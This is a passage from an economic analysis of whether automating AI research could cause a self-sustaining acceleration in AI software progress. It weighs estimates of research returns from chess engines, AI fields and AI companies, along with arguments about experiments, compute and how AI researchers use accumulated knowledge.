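| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | 1 |

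If ε is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour. If it is below 1, the fixed experiments cap effort, and progress can keep accelerating forever only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a φ "fairly implausible", because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

They estimated ε from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simplest version of their model gives an ε of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour can easily replace computation.

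The simplest version assumes that a useful experiment stays the same size. But if it must be nearly as large as the training run of a leading model, experiments have become much more expensive as models have grown. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts near-frontier experiments by dividing research computation by the computation used to train a leading model. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of ε falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for strict complements.

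Which version is right depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. Small experiments can miss what matters at large scale, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation at every company, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year and final training runs 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not bias ε if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

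The fixed ratio weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. If that were true, and experiments and labour were strict complements, the companies would have had no reason to hire more researchers. Yet total staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Either the number of experiments changed or researchers learned to get more out of each one, and the regression allows for neither.

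### Cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson replied to Whitfill and Wu that the number of experiments can grow even if hardware is fixed. Software that halves the computation needed to train a model also halves the computation needed to test an idea on that model, so the same hardware can support twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. When both inputs double, research effort doubles, however poorly one substitutes for the other. Whatever the value of ε, φ must then exceed 1 − λ, which is 0 if λ is 1.

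This argument also affects the estimate of ε. If better software lets each unit of computation do more research, the effective price of computation has fallen faster than the rental price of hardware. When prices are adjusted on the assumption that software efficiency doubles every eight months, the first estimate of ε drops from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call the adjusted results "qualitatively similar", but the estimate has moved from above the threshold to below it, though only by about one standard error. If Davidson is right, however, crossing that threshold no longer matters, because labour and experiments grow together.

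One difficulty is that experiments consist largely of training models, whereas the AI systems doing the research are trained models being run. Software for training and software for running models may improve at different rates. If experiments and the AI systems' research work are complements, the one that improves more slowly limits research, so both must improve fast enough.

The reply also fails if every experiment has to be near the frontier in size. Better software increases the effective size of training runs and experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change. A company could avoid this for a while by holding its leading model at a fixed capability and using the compute this saves to run more experiments.

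Better software probably reduces the compute needed for experiments somewhat, because much of past software progress has reduced the compute needed for training. If a 1 per cent improvement in software cut the compute needed for experiments by half a per cent, and ε were 1, φ would have to exceed 0.55 with Davidson and Houlden's values of λ and α. This threshold is halfway between those for fixed and fully scaling experiments.

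### A direct effect and a loop through capability

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that doesn't depend on a particular formula for combining labour and experiments:

φ + (response of new knowledge to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software) > 1

φ is the direct effect, and the product of the two responses, which are elasticities, is the strength of a loop in which better software makes AI systems more capable and more capable systems improve the software further. If AI capability affects new knowledge only through research effort, the condition becomes

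r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software) > 1

where r is λ/(1 − φ), as before. The product of the last two factors is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1 per cent. With η (eta) for this percentage, φ must exceed 1 − ηλ. The assumption R = k·A makes η equal to 1. With fixed experiments and an ε of 1, η equals α.

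The condition does not require these elasticities to stay constant, so an acceleration can be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that two processes each take half of an AI system's computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, but further improvements to it can never make the whole system more than twice as efficient. A component can also be close to its own limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity and so can improve at most twofold.

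In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches 0 when software is as good as it can get. If r starts at 1.2 and that limit is 40 doublings away, progress accelerates for about seven doublings and then slows.

Because elasticities change, a field can also accelerate substantially before slowing down, even if it fails the strict condition for an ε below 1. With ε at 0.89, experiments fixed, α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, η starts at 0.5 and φ must exceed 0.7 for progress to accelerate. After AI labour has grown 100-fold, η is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.78. After a millionfold increase, η is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.91. A field with a φ of 0.8 would accelerate until its AI workforce had grown about 270-fold, then slow down. Whitfill and Wu's condition correctly rules out endless acceleration in this case, but it does not rule out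 a very large acceleration.

### Which measure of software tracks researchers

R = k·A is true by definition if A measures how many equally able AI researchers a given amount of hardware can run. Running efficiency (also called inference efficiency) measures this directly, because halving the computation for each task doubles the number of researchers the hardware can run. Most data on AI software concern training efficiency, or how little computation it takes to create a model with a given level of performance. Epoch AI warns that its computer vision data measure training efficiency and that its reinforcement learning data measure how few trials a system needs to learn, neither of which is exactly what the growth model requires.

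A company can use better training methods to get the same model with less computation, or a more capable model with the same computation. To put both gains into one measure, Davidson and Houlden ask how many extra copies of the model would be as useful as the improvement in ability. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.5 doublings of the AI workforce, and settle on 2. Half a doubling comes from models that need less computation to run, and the rest from greater ability. The 1.7 figure is based on small machine-learning experiments, and the 2.5 figure on studies of human productivity.

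Figures from Cunningham and colleagues provide a rough check on Davidson and Houlden's range. They write effective AI labour as C^γ·K, where C is capability, K is the computation used to run AI researchers, and γ (gamma) measures how much capability counts relative to the number of researchers. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and estimate that a 1 per cent rise in training efficiency raises C by about 6.5 per cent. These figures imply that the 1 per cent rise has the same effect as adding 1.0 to 2.0 per cent more researchers, without counting any reduction in the computation needed to run each one. The corresponding part of Davidson and Houlden's range is 1.2 to 2.0.

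The agreement is not strong evidence for either range. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Neither range comes from observing AI systems doing AI research.

The exchange rate between training efficiency and researchers strongly affects the threshold for φ. In the table, λ is 0.6 and knowledge is measured by training efficiency.

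| Rise in AI labour from a 1% gain in training efficiency | φ must exceed if labour is the only input | φ must exceed with fixed experiments (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2.5% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The first row assumes that greater ability doesn't help research and that only lower running costs matter. In the last row, AI could accelerate its own software even with considerable fishing-out and λ below 1. Converting φ from training efficiency into units of effective AI researchers would make every threshold in the middle column 0.4. The exchange rate therefore determines what a φ estimated from training data implies about acceleration.

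Before full automation, the feedback is weaker because AI labour is only one of several inputs. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the response of research effort to AI capability as γ times the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. If γ is 0.3 and the share is 10 per cent, η is only about 0.2. They found no published data on this share. It may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

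Better software may also make each AI researcher think faster. In Davidson and Houlden's model, running 30 times as many copies speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, while making each copy think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Speed helps more because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With fixed experiments, φ would have to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.7 if every improvement went into speed. But fast researchers still have to wait for results, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

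### Ability as a separate condition

Because R = k·A describes growth in the amount of AI work, Ord calls the result an efficiency or labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that treating ability as equivalent to extra copies can also make acceleration look too easy. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an AI system's capability determines which research tasks it can do, and its running efficiency determines how much of that work it does with a given amount of computation.

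The tasks are complements, so those that only people can do limit total research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and people must still do a tenth of them, research effort can never exceed 100 times what the human staff could achieve alone, however many AI copies the company runs.

A lasting acceleration therefore requires two conditions. The first is ηλ/β > 1, where η is now the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the amount of AI labour. The second is that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough. With λ at 0.6, φ at 0.5 and the same elasticity between tasks, each doubling of software must cut that share by more than a quarter. AI research never has to become fully automated, as long as that share keeps shrinking at this rate.

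Progress on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. If AI systems become able to do more tasks but don't need less computation per task, a company has to spread the same computation over more work. Tadepalli leaves out the computation for experiments and for training new models, so a shortage of either could still stop an acceleration even when both conditions hold.

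## What estimates for AI research show

AI systems do not yet do all the research on AI software anywhere, so every estimate of r comes from research that people directed. Economists infer λ and β by comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Erdil and colleagues did this in 2024 for five kinds of software. Later estimates for AI either reuse their method or divide one growth rate by the other.

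### A chess engine with good records

The best data are on the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a distributed computing platform where developers test proposed changes to the engine. They fitted the idea production function by maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter values that make the observed history most probable.

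The estimates for Stockfish are 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08) and 0.48 for β (0.07), so φ is 0.52. Past work on Stockfish therefore helped its developers. Each doubling of efficiency let the same number of tests produce about 44 per cent more new knowledge. But doubling the number of tests raised progress by only 31 per cent, and r is 0.83. With these values, progress in software that improved itself would slow down, even though past work clearly helps new research. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value slightly above 1.

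Epoch AI gives this result more weight than those for other kinds of software, and calls it weak evidence against a runaway acceleration. The efficiency measure suits the question well because it counts the computation needed to run the engine at a given strength. The measure of effort is less suitable because tests use computer time, so this λ describes how progress responds to more experiments. The response to more researchers might be quite different.

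Stockfish also shows how misleading it can be to estimate r by dividing growth rates. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.4, which is almost three times the fitted r. The ratio equals r only on a balanced growth path, and Stockfish was far from one. With the fitted parameters, tests growing by 23 per cent a year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent.

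Unlike the American productivity data, the chess data show that research effort matters (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues warn, however, that developers may run more tests when the engine looks promising, which could make the estimate of λ too high or too low. They looked for something that changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

### One growth rate per field

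For other software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and linear programming (a standard method of optimisation). They measured research effort by the number of different authors who had published on each subject, according to the OpenAlex database.

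Two growth rates cannot determine both λ and β. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of plausible values for each parameter (the prior) and uses the data to narrow it. The table gives the medians, with 90 per cent intervals for r.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | λ | φ | r | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.41 | 0.02 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
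| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.48 | −0.02 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.14 | 0.35 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.26 | −0.29 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

All four medians of r are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and SAT solvers have the weakest output data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining another study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency. The intervals also assume that the equation is correct and that the right authors were counted. With one observation per field, nobody can check either assumption.

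In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models, counting people who wrote papers on natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, allow for either a slowdown or an acceleration.

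### Why λ comes out above 1

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over the three fields, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That makes φ about −0.01, so past knowledge neither helps nor hinders research on balance, and the case for acceleration depends entirely on λ. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much new knowledge.

A λ above 1 implies the opposite of duplication. Erdil and colleagues say the survey by Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which means a λ well below 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic and attribute the result to a lack of data that could separate the two exponents. They hope the ratio is more reliable.

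The statistical method may have produced the high λ. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same prior, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. Suppose the data then showed only that λ/β was 1.44. A high λ and a low β would explain that ratio equally well, so the method would raise λ and lower β by the same factor. The median of λ would become √1.44, or 1.2, and the median of β would become 1/1.2, or 0.83. Any field with an r above 1 would therefore tend to get a λ above 1, whether or not its researchers duplicated each other's work. The published medians for computer vision are somewhat higher for both parameters, but the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, which is too wide to tell us much about duplication.

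A missing input could have the same effect. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew by about 90 per cent a year. Suppose that computation for experiments tripled every year and made up two thirds of research input, and authors the rest. Total research input would then have grown 2.6-fold a year. If the true λ were 1, β would be 1.02 and r would be 0.98. An economist who counted only authors would need a λ of about 1.5 to explain the same progress with the same β. That is close to the published 1.41, although the growth rate and share of computation are only assumptions.

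The two explanations lead to different corrections when λ is capped at 1. If computation is the missing input, β should stay at about 1.01, and r falls from 1.39 to 0.99. Progress would then continue at almost its present pace. If the high λ comes from the prior, the ratio r is the better-measured quantity, so it stays at 1.39 and β falls to 0.72. φ then rises to 0.28, which means that past knowledge helps new research. With the cap, whether r exceeds 1 therefore depends on how much of past progress came from computation.

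### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the averaged figures to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. With λ − β at 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 8.5 doublings, a 360-fold improvement, the growth rate has risen tenfold.

For the length of the first doubling, they use an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get

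4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The table repeats the calculation with λ reduced.

| Assumption | λ | β | φ | r | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages used by Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | −0.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| λ capped, β unchanged | 1 | 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 | never |
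| λ capped, r unchanged | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| λ at 0.6, r unchanged | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.39 | 37 months |

For a given r above 1, the uncertainty about λ changes the time by a factor of about two, which matters much less than whether r is above 1.

The calculation also assumes that the number of effective AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality, that r stays constant, and that neither computation nor data runs short. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fails at very high research effort. Here it gives infinite software quality at month 19, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every two weeks, whereas a large training run can take three months.

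The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump when automation arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. Such a workforce would probably speed up research immediately, unless the need to run experiments held it back.

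Accounting for the computation that experiments need could easily reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation makes up about two thirds of research input at OpenAI. If computation stays fixed and labour can partly replace it, only the remaining third of the input grows with software, and every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. The reduction is smaller if better software also reduces the computation that experiments need.

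Davidson and Houlden's forecast allows for some of this uncertainty. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI software research compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. These are years of total progress, and they assume that only half of recent progress came from software, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress at the recent rate. The percentages are judgements based on a simulation, so they are not independent evidence about r.

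### Growth rates inside AI companies

An alternative to counting authors is to measure the inputs of the companies that build the leading models. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computation weighted at two thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency for language models improved about threefold, so r is

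ln 3/ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95

The weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computation. Computation therefore made up 59 per cent of the total, or about 75 per cent after including employees' equity and excluding staff who don't do research. Choosing between these percentages hardly affects r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99. The assumption of balanced growth matters more, since for Stockfish the same shortcut gave an estimate nearly three times the fitted value.

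Cunningham and colleagues reach almost the same figure. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental computation have each tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. They then calculate how useful better AI must be to its developers for progress to accelerate even if human labour and training computation stop growing.

With r at 1 and their figure of 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, the response of research effort to capability must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their threshold is 15 per cent more research effort per index point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

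To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey the company published with its Claude Mythos Preview model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

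The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up engineers speeds up only part of the research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, or 2 to 4 per cent per point. But averaging over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

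The threshold depends on r, which in turn depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate, some for pre-training alone (the first and largest stage of training, usually on general text) and some for the whole development process. The last two columns of the table show r and the threshold recalculated for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

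| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of leading models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.10 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration under the tenfold estimate, but less than a quarter of what is needed under the estimate for small models. The conclusion that AI development has not yet reached the threshold therefore depends on the choice of threefold growth. It is more secure if productivity actually rose twofold or less, because 4 per cent per point is below every threshold in the table.

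### Which way the errors run

Counting authors can bias r in either direction. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If the 90 per cent annual growth in vision authors mostly reflects existing researchers moving to deep learning, the relevant workforce grew more slowly and r is higher than 1.45. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, which help train networks with many layers. Language models use them, but they came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible. Adding every vision researcher, however, would include many whose work has nothing to do with language.

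Company data leave out academics. Ho and Whitfill think staff and computation have probably grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies, so including academics would raise r. The correction would be smaller if ideas from outside the companies were less useful because nobody had tested them at large scale.

Growing computation mostly biases estimates of r upwards, because author counts leave out experiments and because larger training runs made some algorithms more valuable. Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in March 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Davidson lowers his own estimate of r for both reasons. His deduction for experiments is smaller than one might expect, because the number of near-frontier experiments that companies could run has hardly grown. After this deduction, and before the next one, his median was still about 3.

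The next deduction accounts for growth in hardware. Whenever computation grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked at a scale nobody had tried before, where the easy discoveries were still available. With hardware fixed, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. An estimate of φ from years when computation was growing is therefore too high for a period without new hardware.

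Leaving out post-training gains biases estimates of r downwards. Most estimates measure only how efficiently developers pre-train a model, but models also improve through later training and better software for using tools. The gap between threefold and tenfold growth in the table suggests that including these gains could double r if research effort is the same in both cases. But the extra gains may have come from staff and computation that the threefold estimate of effort leaves out, in which case the growth rates of both software and research effort would rise.

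The difference between training and running efficiency could also matter. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of this, and nobody has estimated r for the rest. This is a serious gap because running efficiency directly determines how many AI researchers a company can employ.

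These errors are about as large as the differences between the estimates, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Dividing r by three because experiments are held fixed would outweigh doubling it to include post-training gains, but the division could be unnecessary if experiments came to need less compute. The published intervals cover only the uncertainty within each model, so the real uncertainty is considerably wider. It is reasonable to treat r as about equally likely to be above or below 1, but not to treat 1.4 or 0.8 as a measurement.

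### Whether economy-wide values carry over

Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the American economy, and Erdil and colleagues put it at 0.25. Epoch AI compares these figures with its higher ones for software and concludes that returns to software research are high. From this comparison, it seems that a growth economist's value of φ could settle the argument about AI. If φ were also −2.1 for AI software, with λ at 1, r would be 0.32 and progress would slow sharply after automation.

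An r of 0.32 is inconsistent with the record of AI software, at least for large models. At that value, research effort would have had to grow about 31-fold a year to triple algorithmic efficiency every year, but staff and computation grew only about threefold.

The two sets of figures also measure knowledge in different units, TFP and computation saved, so they are not directly comparable. Estimates of r vary widely between industries. With λ at 1, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for computer chips, measured by transistor density, and between 0.14 and 0.22 for corn yields. An average over such cases would be no guide to AI software. A higher r for software than for the economy also does not show that software researchers run out of ideas more slowly, because doubling efficiency may be a smaller achievement than doubling TFP.

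The estimate for small models, 0.37, is close to the economy-wide one, but the two have different units, and nothing in either set of data explains the agreement. The similarity is therefore weak support for using the economy-wide value once computation stops growing.

Some of the economic evidence does carry over to software, where estimates of φ are below 1, as they are in almost every field that economists have studied. Cunningham and colleagues therefore take the older work on software, including Eth and Davidson's, as evidence that the stock of knowledge would not sustain an acceleration without growth in AI labour.

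Evidence on λ is also easier to apply across fields, because λ doesn't depend on how one measures knowledge. It does depend on how one measures effort and how suddenly effort expands, and AI researchers might coordinate better or worse than people. Still, the many signs of duplication in other fields are a good reason to distrust a λ of 1.4. Studies of the economy and of AI software use the same equation and conclude that φ is below 1, but one can infer almost nothing from the economy-wide estimate of φ about whether r exceeds 1 for software.

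### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data will add little, and propose experiments in three areas:

- **Data.** Researchers would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think an acceleration driven by software less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce and filter data.
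- **Computation.** An organisation would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discovered. Because chance would decide who got more, the results would not depend on companies' reasons for expanding.
- **Scale.** Researchers would develop algorithms in small training runs and check whether they still worked in large ones. If they usually did, fixed hardware would be less of an obstacle.

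These experiments are expensive. Testing an algorithm at the scale of a leading model takes as much computation as training one, so only a few companies could do it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that gives the random budgets to AI agents instead of people. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both, which would be cheaper still. The answer for both would estimate λ directly. If doubling both made progress 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.58.

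None of these experiments varies how much researchers already know, so none would measure φ directly. But if economists knew λ, they could calculate φ from the ratio r as 1 − λ/r. If r is 1.39, φ is 0.28 when λ is 1, and 0.58 when λ is 0.58. Economists would also need better estimates of r for this calculation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how fast their algorithms improve. AI companies already have most of these figures but publish few of them.

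## Whether automated researchers change how much past knowledge helps

Even a precise estimate of φ from past AI research would only describe how people use existing knowledge. AI systems learn, search and cooperate differently, so φ could change once they do the research. People who make predictions about automated research often confuse a change in φ with two other changes. AI might discover more at any given level of knowledge, which would raise θ, or it might gain more from working in parallel, which would raise λ.

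The table shows why the difference matters. In its scenario, AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to software quality, and λ is initially 0.8 and φ is 0.

| Change | r | Growth rate after software doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | × 0.87 |
| θ rises tenfold | 0.8 | × 0.87 |
| λ rises from 0.8 to 1 | 1 | × 1 |
| φ rises from 0 to 0.3 | 1.14 | × 1.07 |

A rise in θ leaves r unchanged, so it cannot turn a slowdown into a self-sustaining acceleration. But it can produce a very large burst of progress even when r is below 1. If θ rises tenfold, progress is ten times as fast at first, and the growth rate then falls by 13 per cent with each doubling of software. Growth returns to its old rate only after software has improved 100,000-fold. If software had been improving threefold a year, that improvement would take about four years, compared with more than ten at the old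 pace.

The three changes differ in what AI's advantage over people depends on. If AI is ten times as productive as people at every level of knowledge, θ has risen. If its advantage depends on how many researchers work at once, λ is different. φ is higher only if the advantage grows as knowledge accumulates. For φ to be 0.3 higher, AI's output relative to that of people must rise by 23 per cent each time the stock of knowledge doubles.

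Many of the expected benefits of AI do not meet this last condition. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) explains AI's effect on a field by the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, people do the rest at their usual speed, and each task has to wait for the one before, research becomes 3.6 times as fast. This speed-up is the same however much researchers already know, so it is a rise in θ.

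A newer AI system may also be a better researcher because its software has improved. In the model, this counts as more research effort, R. The parameter φ measures how much more the same system would discover with a larger stock of knowledge.

### The burden of knowledge

The best-known argument for a higher φ comes from Benjamin Jones's 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before reaching the frontier. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but narrower specialists have to work in larger teams.

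Jones tested this with records of individual inventors. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, worked in larger teams and moved less often between fields. In fields where inventions built on more prior knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but inventors did not start later. His model predicts this pattern because, in the model, people who enter such fields specialise more instead of studying longer. Other causes, such as expensive equipment that takes many people to run, could explain the trends over time, but they explain the differences between fields somewhat less easily.

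How much the burden lowers φ depends on who R includes. Suppose R includes people who are still training, a research career lasts 40 years, and each doubling of knowledge adds two years of study. Each doubling then reduces a career's output by 5 per cent, which lowers φ by about 0.07. If R includes only people who already do research, longer study reduces R instead of φ. Narrower expertise lowers φ in both cases, because each researcher can use a smaller part of what is known.

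An AI system can largely avoid this burden. Its developers train it on the literature once, and every copy then starts with the same knowledge, whereas human researchers must each learn the material separately. A single system also covers many fields, so it may find that a method from one solves a problem in another.

For this to raise φ from 0 to 0.3, each doubling of knowledge must have reduced human researchers' output by about 19 per cent. Two years of study per doubling would reduce it by much less, so most of the loss would have to come from specialisation and the difficulty of coordinating teams. After ten doublings at that rate, human output would be an eighth of what it would have been without this burden. An AI system without the burden but otherwise equal in ability should then be eight times as productive from the start. A large effect on φ should therefore come with a large immediate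 advantage, especially in old fields with a great deal to learn. The advantage may be smaller in AI research, much of which is recent.

Having absorbed the literature could also limit automated researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond existing concepts. Such a system would be good at using what people know but poor at making the discoveries that open new lines of research. Its φ might be high at first and then fall as the possibilities within existing concepts ran out.

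### AI as a search tool

A researcher who knew the whole literature would still have to decide which ideas to combine. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI as a tool for searching through possible combinations that makes scientists more productive without replacing them. For example, AI might rank candidate molecules so that a laboratory tests only the most promising.

Search can change the spillover parameter, φ, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. Suppose the number of useful pairs grows only in proportion to the number of ideas, from 50 to 100, and a laboratory can test 100 pairs a year.

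| Method | Useful pairs found with 100 ideas | With 200 ideas | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at random | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A tool that makes each test ten times as likely to succeed | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| A tool that identifies every useful pair | 50 | 100 | 1 |

The first tool raises θ tenfold, but the laboratory still loses half its output when the number of ideas doubles. The second tool changes φ, because useful pairs no longer get lost among the useless ones. But with 400 ideas there would be 200 useful pairs, and the laboratory could still test only 100 of them, so φ would fall to 0 until the laboratory could run more tests.

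A real tool learns from data, so it is unlikely to work equally well in every field. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect larger benefits in data-rich areas of biology than in physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from. They also think human judgement is indispensable when data are sparse. If accumulated knowledge brings better data, predictions improve as the stock of knowledge grows and φ rises, but φ may not change if the growing stock mainly brings more combinations that are unlike anything in the data.

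There is some evidence that AI can choose well among research options. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests a higher θ or more effective research effort, but it is evidence about φ only if the advantage also grows with the stock of knowledge.

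### When more automation slows growth

Companies might also use a better search tool to look for smaller discoveries. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas fails more often but adds more knowledge when it succeeds. A successful firm has a monopoly until another firm makes the next innovation.

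AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages firms to try. It also helps their competitors, so monopolies end sooner. This risk is especially high for distant combinations, because they open up many opportunities that competitors can use to replace the firm. Beyond some level of automation, the risk of replacement outweighs the greater ease of combining distant ideas, and firms choose closer ones.

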